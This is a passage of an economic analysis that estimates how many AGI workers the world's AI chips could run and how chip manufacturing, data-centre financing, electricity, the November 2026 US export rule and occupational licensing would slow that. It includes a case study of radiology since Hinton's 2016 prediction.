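The rows rely on uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power, but the number of AI workers can also be calculated from what an AGI costs per hour. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, an AGI that costs $2,500 an hour needs 1,000 of them, and the world's chips could run 40,000 copies. Once its cost has fallen to $50 an hour, it needs 20 H100s and can compete with an office worker who earns that much, but the world's chips could run only 2 million copies, enough to do about 0.2 percent of the world's work. As with the plan checkers, bidding for those copies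 would push the price back up, so the shortage would continue to protect most jobs. Under the same two assumptions about growth, AI workers would take another seven years to equal all human work with better chips alone, or three years with better software as well.

Capacity grows a hundredfold in 5.0 years if it multiplies by 2.5 each year, in 3.9 years if it multiplies by 3.3, and in 3.0 years if it multiplies by 4.6, the rate Epoch AI measured for agents. If each AI worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredfold increase would raise the number of AI workers from 4 million to 400 million, equivalent to about a third of human work.

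Growth may not continue at these rates, but one earlier forecast has held up well so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 107 million will be running by then.

### Chips with other work to do

These totals assume that every chip runs AI workers, but developers need many chips to train models and test ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which it used for research and for serving about a billion people. Companies also use chips to select the advertisements and videos people see. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that this took about half of Meta's computing in mid-2025. If half of the world's chips were used for training and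 other work, the number of AI workers would halve. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would postpone every date by about nine months.

At first, the number of chips an AGI's developer owns could be a tighter limit than the number in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had developed an AGI then, and each copy had needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, its own chips could have run only 170,000 copies, even if none were used for training. It could have rented more chips, but a cloud company with its own AI business might have refused to supply a rival.

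For a few years, a leading developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's computing and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world total.

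### AI workers by tokens

The second conversion starts from the output of today's models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could generate per second. Epoch AI supposes that a single capable Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, runs on all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips supplied about 40 percent of the world's AI computing.

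The chips work in racks of 72. To generate a token, a rack has to read the whole model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory, which takes just under a thousandth of a second. One read can serve many users at once, so output rises with the number of users until the rack is computing as fast as it can. For short requests, this happens at around 870 users. In theory, a rack could then generate more than 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI lowered this figure to 400,000 after checking its calculation against 111 test runs on real hardware.

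Longer requests reduce output sharply, because the rack has to store and reread a record of everything each user has sent. For every 1,000 tokens of output, a typical chatbot request has about 8,000 tokens of input. A typical coding agent request has about 25,000, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000.

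The number of AI workers is then

tokens per second × 3,600 / tokens per human-equivalent hour

| Tokens per human-equivalent hour | 8,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 180 million |
| 100,000 | 720 million | 220 million | 18 million |
| 1 million | 72 million | 22 million | 1.8 million |

The top row corresponds to a model that generates tokens as fast as a person speaks. Current use at technology companies is closer to the other two rows. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's staff use around a million output tokens each per day, or about 125,000 per working hour. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 600,000 tokens per working hour at Claude Opus 4.7's prices. But these tokens help people who are still doing their jobs, and replacing those people might take many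 more.

The chips could have run between 18 million and 220 million AI workers if each used 100,000 tokens per hour and the longer inputs that agents need. The capacity to run agents has since grown 4.6-fold in a year, but the best models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6, which nearly cancels out that growth. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, and if half of its price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, each token costs nearly four times as much to produce.

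Other estimates fall in the same range. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates from market prices that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, at least on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 40 million H100-equivalents would run 80 million AI workers, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the leading models, or billions on efficient open models. One agent could do the work of several people, since agents usually finish a task faster.

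These figures are all based on models that can't yet do a whole job. An AGI might be a much larger model or use far more tokens per hour of work, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast of how many workers the chips could run if AGI is expensive.

### Demand is growing faster than supply

Epoch AI found that the world's chips could meet demand in late 2025 for most kinds of request. Google said it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second. Most of these were probably input, which would leave about 130 million output tokens a second. The research group Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second, again mostly input. Even if all those requests had gone to a model as large as Kimi K2.6, the chips could have handled those of short and medium length.

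Software engineers alone could need more output tokens than the world's chips can supply. There are around 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If that share of all engineers each used as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply 500 million a second with 128,000-token inputs.

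The token counts from Google and Exponential View have both been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI expects supply to grow only 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. At those rates, demand that starts at a sixth of supply catches up in 20 months. Demand can also grow without any new users. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) points out that most AI tools spend most of their time waiting for a person's next instruction, while a digital employee would keep working.

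The comparison has a weakness, which Epoch AI partly acknowledges. The tenfold figure counts tokens that providers have already processed, so there must have been enough chips to process them. Providers probably managed this by moving work to smaller models and running large ones more efficiently. If software improves threefold a year and hardware 3.4-fold, the supply of AI work of a given quality also grows about tenfold. A shortage is therefore most likely for the largest models and the longest tasks, where those methods are hardest to apply. Epoch AI expects providers to reserve the largest models for valuable work such as programming, while most people use smaller ones that soon become as good as today's best.

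An expensive AGI would be one of those large models. AI workers able to run a whole department could be scarce even if cheap AI for writing letters were plentiful.

### Shortages in 2026

The most direct evidence of a shortage is the price of renting chips. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent in 2026, whereas computing normally gets about 20 percent cheaper each year. Such a rise would increase the cost of an AI worker that needs 50 chips, each rented at $2 an hour, from $100 to $130 an hour. A threefold improvement in software would then reduce it to $43. Zhu's finding that tokens of a given quality did not get cheaper between January and July 2026 is consistent with a shortage in those months, but it doesn't prove that the shortage was the cause.

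Some companies rationed their services instead of raising prices. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic counted sessions at peak hours more heavily against subscribers' usage limits, and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant each week reached 4 million. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, GitHub at one point stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant, and companies that hadn't reserved H100s could no longer count on getting them from the big cloud providers.

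Anthropic also agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one entire data centre and part of another. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. A company might limit heavy users even when chips were plentiful, because a flat monthly fee gives those users no reason to hold back. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* notes that Anthropic's chatbot was available 98.92 percent of the time over 30 days, which means about eight hours of outages, but software faults cause outages too. Rental prices are stronger evidence because they reflect what many different buyers are willing to pay.

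Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage is temporary. He attributes the crunch in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development, and says a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way. If he is right, the rental price of older chips such as the H100 should soon start to fall again, and providers should relax their limits without raising prices. Idle chips at the big cloud companies would be even stronger evidence for his view.

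Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on how scarce chips are. In an overview updated in November, Epoch AI still describes demand as exceeding supply, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. But Anthropic also priced Fable 5.2 well below the model it replaced, and a company severely short of chips would have had little reason to do that. A new use for AI as large as programming could tighten the market again, and an AGI able to do most jobs would create many such uses at once.

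## What limits the building of more computing capacity

How long AI workers stay scarce depends on how fast the industry can build computing capacity. A data centre needs chips, electricity and other inputs from several industries, and it can't run if any of them is missing, so the slowest supplier limits how fast capacity grows.

### From lithography machine to power station

| Step | Main suppliers | Typical time for a large expansion |
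|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | One to two years |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to four years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel and specialist assembly firms | One to two years |
| Servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Months |
| Data-centre buildings | Cloud companies and their contractors | One to three years |
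| Grid connection and power | Utilities, grid operators and turbine makers | Two to six years |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of those that print the finest circuits. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 percent in 2028, which would be a 69 percent increase over the two years. *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that this will not meet demand and that ASML is looking for ways to expand further. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers are eager to secure orders as far ahead as 2030.

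The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. In January TSMC (2026) planned to invest between $52 billion and $56 billion this year, and in July it raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By October it had nearly 20 factories under construction and expected to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest kind, in 2027, according to the Chinese transcript of that month's earnings call in 张 (2026). TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion in July, but in October he described the supply of equipment as tight.

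An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Judging by profits, memory seems at least as scarce as wafers. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, which means the company sells its products for about seven times what they cost to make. TSMC's own margin was 67.7 percent, which puts its prices at about three times cost. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in scarcity, because Wei has chosen not to multiply TSMC's prices. He wants his customers to survive, so TSMC rations its wafers among them instead.

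Packaging joins the processor and its memory into a single unit. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology from Intel, because TSMC can sell more wafers if Intel packages some of the chips. Focus Taiwan reported in April that TSMC also works with outside assembly firms to raise output.

Racks, cooling and electricity seemed to be in better supply. When Wei asked the big cloud companies about power, they said they had started working on it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. They had a motive to say so, because a glut of chips would lower their costs. 张's transcript contains somewhat better evidence. TSMC sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and Wei reported in October that the feedback was good. The tightest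 constraints in late 2026 therefore seem to be in chip production, which includes wafers, memory and packaging.

Electricity could become the main limit on new computing capacity within a few years. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a projection that this will triple by 2028, or grow about 25 percent a year. If AI computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the computing done per unit of electricity has to double every year, or AI has to take electricity from other uses. Chips made with TSMC's next major process, due in 2028, will use only 25 to 30 percent less power than its 2-nanometre chips at the same speed, so most of the gain would have to come from better chip designs.

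### Why today's orders set the supply of 2029

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build and, according to Focus Taiwan, another one to two years to begin mass production. In January, Wei expected TSMC's upcoming spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027; he was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. TSMC invested $101 billion in total from 2023 to 2025, and it is now spending at nearly twice that period's yearly rate. Next year's chips will come mostly from factories that TSMC paid for when it was spending less.

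It should therefore surprise nobody that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as reported by 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. The same Korean article gives the historical growth of TSMC's capacity as only 5 to 9 percent a year. AI computing has grown far faster than that because

growth of AI computing = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing per wafer

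and the last two factors have done most of the work. The share can't rise above 100 percent. AI accelerators, the main type of AI chip, brought in somewhat under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Suppose they start with a fifth of all advanced wafers, wafer output grows 30 percent a year, and each wafer yields 40 percent more computing every year. For AI computing to grow 2.5-fold a year, AI's share has to rise by 37 percent a year, and AI uses every wafer after about five years. From then on, growth is 1.3 × 1.4, or 1.8-fold a year. A hundredfold increase takes 7.7 years at that rate, compared with 5.0 years at the present one.

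The slowdown would start earlier if phone makers and carmakers refused to give up their wafers, and later if the number of factories grew faster than 30 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would already be several times TSMC's historical rate.

### Why chipmakers hesitate

Wei admitted in January that he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real, and said that investing so much without care would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent months questioning cloud companies about their business and checking their finances. He also discounts customers' forecasts. He thinks each one is honest, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If two rivals each expect to win 60 percent of a market, they will together ask for 120 percent of the chips it needs.

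A chipmaker can rationally hold back on new factories even when its customers are desperate for chips. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion to build and brings in $30 billion over its life, after running costs, if there is enough demand to fill it, and nothing otherwise. Building it makes sense only if the chance of filling it is above two thirds. An AI company that goes without those chips might lose $100 billion in sales, but the chipmaker doesn't bear that loss. Undersupply even helps the chipmaker by keeping its existing factories full, which makes them more profitable. TSMC's finance chief cited high utilisation as a reason for its margins.

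Competition gives TSMC a reason to build more. A JPMorgan analyst pointed out on the July call that a long shortage is not in a market leader's interest, because customers will go elsewhere. Samsung and Intel want those customers, and Elon Musk plans to build a chip factory called TeraFab. TSMC still declined in July to publish a three-year spending plan of the kind it had issued during the pandemic, but by October Wei said that the company did not intend to leave business to others.

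Customers can reduce the risk by paying in advance or by promising to buy a factory's output whatever happens. The AI company in the example could cover the whole $20 billion and still come out ahead. Whether such a promise is credible depends on the company's finances.

### Can AI pay for its data centres?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Patel (2026) estimates investment in AI infrastructure at a little over $1 trillion this year and more than $2 trillion in 2028. Gillin cites a narrower estimate from the financial-data company Fitch, which expects the five largest cloud companies to spend $750 billion on data centres this year, three quarters of it for AI. Much of the money goes to Nvidia. The news agency Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it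 from data centres.

David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital devised a well-known estimate of the revenue needed to justify such purchases, which he updated in *AI's $600B Question* in 2024. He started from Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue and doubled it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50 percent. Nvidia was then heading for $150 billion a year, which gave $600 billion. The same calculation for the latest quarter is

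4 × $108 billion × 2 × 2 = $1.7 trillion

The chips bought in one year have to earn this amount over their whole life. If they last five years, that comes to about $345 billion a year, but each later year's purchases add to the amount that must be earned. The true total is higher because the calculation leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and others.

Patel's figures on what computing earns are more encouraging. Renting a megawatt of computing capacity costs an AI company roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic's revenue per megawatt has reached $50 million. At the start of the year the leading AI companies still depended on investors' money. Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter, and Patel thought OpenAI might do so in the third. However, these two companies use only about a third of the new capacity, and their results don't prove that the rest will be profitable.

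Lenders and shareholders have doubts about AI investment. 박 reports that Asian chip shares fell sharply in October amid worries about rising interest rates, the returns on AI investment and calls to slow AI development. Patel's interview also discusses whether the cloud companies' borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

Even with willing lenders, spending can't rise fast enough to sustain the recent growth in computing for long. If chips deliver 27 percent more computing per dollar each year, buying 2.5 times as much computing each year means almost doubling the budget. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, annual spending would reach about $30 trillion in 2031, a quarter of the world's current annual output. Patel's forecast implies slower growth, with spending doubling in two years, or rising about 41 percent a year. Purchases of computing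 would then grow 1.8-fold a year with the same improvement in chips, or 2.1-fold with the 1.5-fold annual hardware gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Limits on both spending and wafer supply therefore suggest slower growth in computing by the end of the decade, unless AI itself makes the world economy much larger.

### The American licence rule of November 2026

Governments can also decide who gets the chips. For several years the US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions.

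A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, enough to run about 75 AI workers if each needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

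The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American companies are exempt.

Within days, Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI,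 may have to postpone its next flagship model to 2027. These accounts come from unnamed sources. Z.AI's model was also already late, partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers.

The rule changes who can use the chips more than how many exist. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace the Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, although a single month's drop could have other causes. The rule might free up a little capacity for an American AGI, but it could keep AI workers scarce in China for years longer than elsewhere, especially since China gets, by Patel's estimate, less than 10 percent of new computing capacity.

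### Local bans and grid rules

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly in the United States. Gillin cites a September poll in which three quarters of Americans opposed new ones in their own communities, and counts more than 130 protests. People expect data centres to increase demand for power and water and to reduce jobs, and they object to this more than to the noise of construction.

A local ban mostly moves construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and electricity, and resumed on a small scale in 2022. Developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor instead, which has since become one of Asia's largest data-centre hubs. Ireland's grid operator decided around the start of 2022 to accept no new data centres near Dublin until 2028, and companies took their projects to other countries. Moving a project still delays it,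 because the developer has to find land, apply for permits and join the queue for a grid connection again. If most places with spare power refused new data centres at once, developers would have few places left to build.

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in an old factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, and ran many of them on gas turbines while it waited for grid power. Residents and environmental groups objected to the fumes and the lack of permits. The county approved 15 of the turbines in 2025, a year after xAI started using them. xAI could move this fast partly because local officials tolerated the turbines, which a company can't count on everywhere.

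Grid rules can limit the strain on other users without stopping construction. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect new sites of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. A data centre that lost power for 50 hours a year would lose only about 0.6 percent of its computing. Rules like this have little effect on the number of AI workers, whereas a six-year wait for a grid connection could leave a region with a small fraction of the capacity investors wanted to build.

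### Do high prices bring new supply?

Evidence from the past year partly supports the idea that high prices end a shortage. In January TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by close to 30 percent in 2026. It raised the forecast to slightly above 40 percent in July and about 44 percent in October. Factories begun this year could not have contributed, so the company increased output from its existing ones by making its lines more productive and converting equipment for older 5-nanometre chips to make 3-nanometre ones.

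Revenue growth overstates the increase in wafers, however. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average price per wafer had risen about 20 percent in each of the past two years, partly because customers were buying more advanced wafers. If the average price rose 20 percent again, 44 percent revenue growth would mean only 20 percent more wafers.

Construction has sped up too. TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a generation of chips once it had reached its target. It is now adding four new 3-nanometre factories, two in Taiwan and one each in Arizona and Japan. 张 reports that the Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. The earlier factory next door took four and a half years to go from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

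Supply has grown faster than forecast, but demand has grown faster still. In January Wei hoped to narrow the gap between them. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that in October he said the gap was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests. The evidence gives little reason to expect relief in 2027, but Evans's view that the shortage is temporary could still prove right around 2028, when the factories that TSMC is paying for now begin to deliver.

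### What an AGI's earnings could buy

An AGI would give investors a much stronger reason to build. If each copy needed 20 H100s and did work worth $100 an hour, it would earn $876,000 a year running day and night. At $25,000 a chip, and as much again for the rest of the data centre, the equipment would cost $1 million and pay for itself in about 14 months, ignoring electricity and other running costs. An AI company could then pay for whole chip factories in advance, and TSMC would have no reason to hesitate to expand. Money and reluctance to invest would largely stop limiting construction, at least until so many copies were at work that the price of their labour fell.

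AI companies could also ease some physical limits by outbidding other buyers for existing wafers. Smartphones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, and high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68 percent. If every smartphone wafer could go to high-performance computing instead, output of those chips would rise by about 31 percent. That one-time gain would equal three or four months of growth at the recent rate, and it would require matching increases in memory and packaging.

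Factory construction is harder to speed up. Wei says there are "no shortcuts" in his industry, however much money a newcomer or a government has. He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but TSMC's record supports his claim. Its factories still take years to build, even though it has had eager customers, generous governments and more than $100 billion in the bank. If an AGI arrived in January 2027, factories funded by its earnings would reach volume production between 2030 and 2032.

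Capacity would keep growing in the meantime because of commitments companies have already made. At 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold a year, it would be 6 to 16 times as large after three years. The world's chips could run about 2 million copies of this AGI today and 12 million to 31 million by the end of 2029, enough to do 1 to 3 percent of human work. If better software also cut the computing each copy needs by two-thirds every year, the same chips could run 315 million to 840 million copies, enough to do 29 to 77 percent of human work. Slow construction would therefore hold an AGI back for most of a decade only if its developers failed to make it more efficient.

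## Legal limits on using AI: cases from regulated work

Even if an AGI were cheap to run and chips were plentiful, it would still need legal permission to do many jobs. A dentist trained in Peru can't practice in Ohio without a license there, and neither could an AGI, however skilled. How much such rules would slow AGI's economic impact depends on how much work they cover and how long governments keep them.

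### How a rule keeps AI out

| Rule | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational licence | Only people with a government licence may do the work | Nursing, law, plumbing |
| Approval before sale | Nobody may sell a product until a regulator has checked it | Software that reads X-rays |
| Human signature or presence | A person has to sign the result or be there | Building plans, prescriptions |
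| Liability | Whoever uses the AI pays for the harm it does | A missed tumour |
| Payment and insurance | Insurers pay only for human work, or refuse to cover AI | Malpractice policies |
| Union contract | The employer promises not to replace members | Ports on the American east coast |
| Ban | Nobody may use AI for the purpose | AI therapy in Illinois |

The fire code protected the plan checkers' jobs because they had to read every drawing before signing it. A signature requirement protects far fewer jobs when signing takes little time. Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan and reads 48 in an eight-hour day. If software does the reading and the radiologist only glances at each scan for a minute before signing, they can handle 480. The hospital then needs a tenth as many radiologists, even though a doctor still signs every report.

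Liability can keep AI out of work that no law forbids it to do. Say a hospital would save $2 million a year by letting software read scans alone, but each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a defect that costs $20 million in damages. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the software pays off on average, but a hospital with $10 million in reserves can't risk it without insurance. Insurers are wary too, because copies of one program can make the same mistake in a hundred hospitals on the same day, whereas doctors mostly make their mistakes independently.

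### A fifth of workers hold a licence

In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans, or about 35 million people, held a government licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The shares of jobs and wages below come from job counts and average pay in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

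| Occupations | Workers with a licence | Share of all jobs | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health practitioners | 71.3% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Legal | 59.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Education and libraries | 48.3% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Management | 18.0% | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Business and finance | 17.3% | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Construction | 16.3% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Health, law and education together make up 13 percent of jobs and 17 percent of wages. The true wage shares of law and medicine are higher, because the survey leaves out self-employed people such as law partners and doctors who own their practices.

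The 21.6 percent figure is only a rough guide to how much work the law reserves for people. A licensed electrician also writes quotes and orders cable, which anyone may do, while an unlicensed paralegal may draft a contract only because a lawyer takes responsibility for it.

Unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent of wage and salary workers (McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz 2026, *Workers’ ‘Resolve Drives Increase In Unionization In 2025’*). Only some union contracts restrict automation, so 11.2 percent is an upper limit on the share of workers whose contracts do. Many teachers and nurses are both licensed and represented by a union, so licences and unions together cover between 22 and 33 percent of workers. Payment rules matter most in health care, which accounts for about 18 percent of American output. Liability affects nearly every job to some degree.

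Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of how much licensing could limit the gains from AI. If the licensed fifth of work stayed entirely human while everything else became free and unlimited, output would rise 1.9-fold with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, and 4.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a similar model in which people who lose their jobs to AI move into the remaining work. Output then rises about 9-fold with the lower elasticity and 21-fold with the higher one. Over ten years, the lower elasticity implies growth of about 7 percent a year if displaced workers don't move into licensed work, and about 24 percent if they do.

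But licensing also makes it harder for people to move into these jobs. An accountant who lost a job to AI would need about a decade to become a doctor, and would have to compete for a limited number of training places. The lower figures may therefore be more accurate for medicine, and the higher ones for trades that people can learn in a year.

### Radiology after Hinton's prediction

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists and said that people should stop training them. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* recounts that he expected AI to do the job better within five to ten years, a period that has now ended.

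Many AI radiology products have reached the American market. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) counts 25 devices in 2016, and Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counts 1,039 by December 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 AI medical devices in September 2026, of which 76 percent, or about 1,230, are for radiology.

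Radiologists are still employed, and their pay has risen. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives their average income in 2025 as $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015, or roughly 9 percent after inflation. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* gives a higher average, $571,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, with a mean wage of $353,960, but its survey leaves out the self-employed. CNN cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

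Staff who take the images are scarce too. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Both run training programmes for such workers, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

Much of the explanation is technical. According to Works in Progress, most models detect a single finding in a single kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. About 60 percent of the models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developer never used. One radiologist's model misidentified surgical staples as bleeding.

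A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading scans. They spent the rest on activities such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. One reader objected that the study counted meals as working time, and that many radiologists teach little and perform no procedures on patients, so a typical radiologist may spend most of the working day on images.

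If software did all the reading, which takes 36 percent of radiologists' time, hospitals would need 36 percent fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. But hospitals could also order more scans, and 56 percent more would use up all the time saved. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists worked much faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

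The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear medical software before anyone can sell it. Software that assists a doctor usually has to perform about as well as a product already on the market, and a doctor still has to read the scan and sign off. Developers of software that works alone must also show that it rejects images it can't read reliably, such as blurry ones. Misdiagnosis accounts for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers also limit the use of AI. Standard policies now often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

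Payment rules have also pushed AI into hospitals before it was useful. In 2001, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying $7 extra for a mammogram if the radiologist used an early kind of detection software. By 2010, radiologists were using the software on about 74 percent of mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms had found that clinics using it performed 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

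People in the field disagree about how much of the obstacle is legal now. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March that the hospitals could replace a great many radiologists with AI as soon as the rules allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Seth replies in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that AI still lacks judgement in unclear cases and that nobody has settled who would be responsible for its errors. He adds that radiologists' salaries are less than 1 percent of hospitals' operating costs. Both men have an interest in the question, since Katz wants to cut his wage bill and Seth is a radiologist who works for a company that sells software to radiologists.

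The profession has tried to keep the rules strict. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that two American radiology societies asked the FDA not to develop a route to approval for autonomous AI yet, because they said such software was not close to safe enough. Their position was reasonable, given how much accuracy varied between hospitals.

For most of the decade, technical problems alone would have kept radiologists in work. Legal limits have started to matter for simple, common tasks, most clearly in breast cancer screening. European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97 percent turn out normal. In September the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms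 alone*.

Vara's main evidence is a study of 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists who used its software found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't. But the radiologists chose when to use it, and they still read every image, so the study did not test the software working alone. Vara monitors each clinic and returns it to full human reading if the results drift. Whether screening programmes use the software will depend on national guidelines, some of which forbid it for now.

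### Driverless taxis

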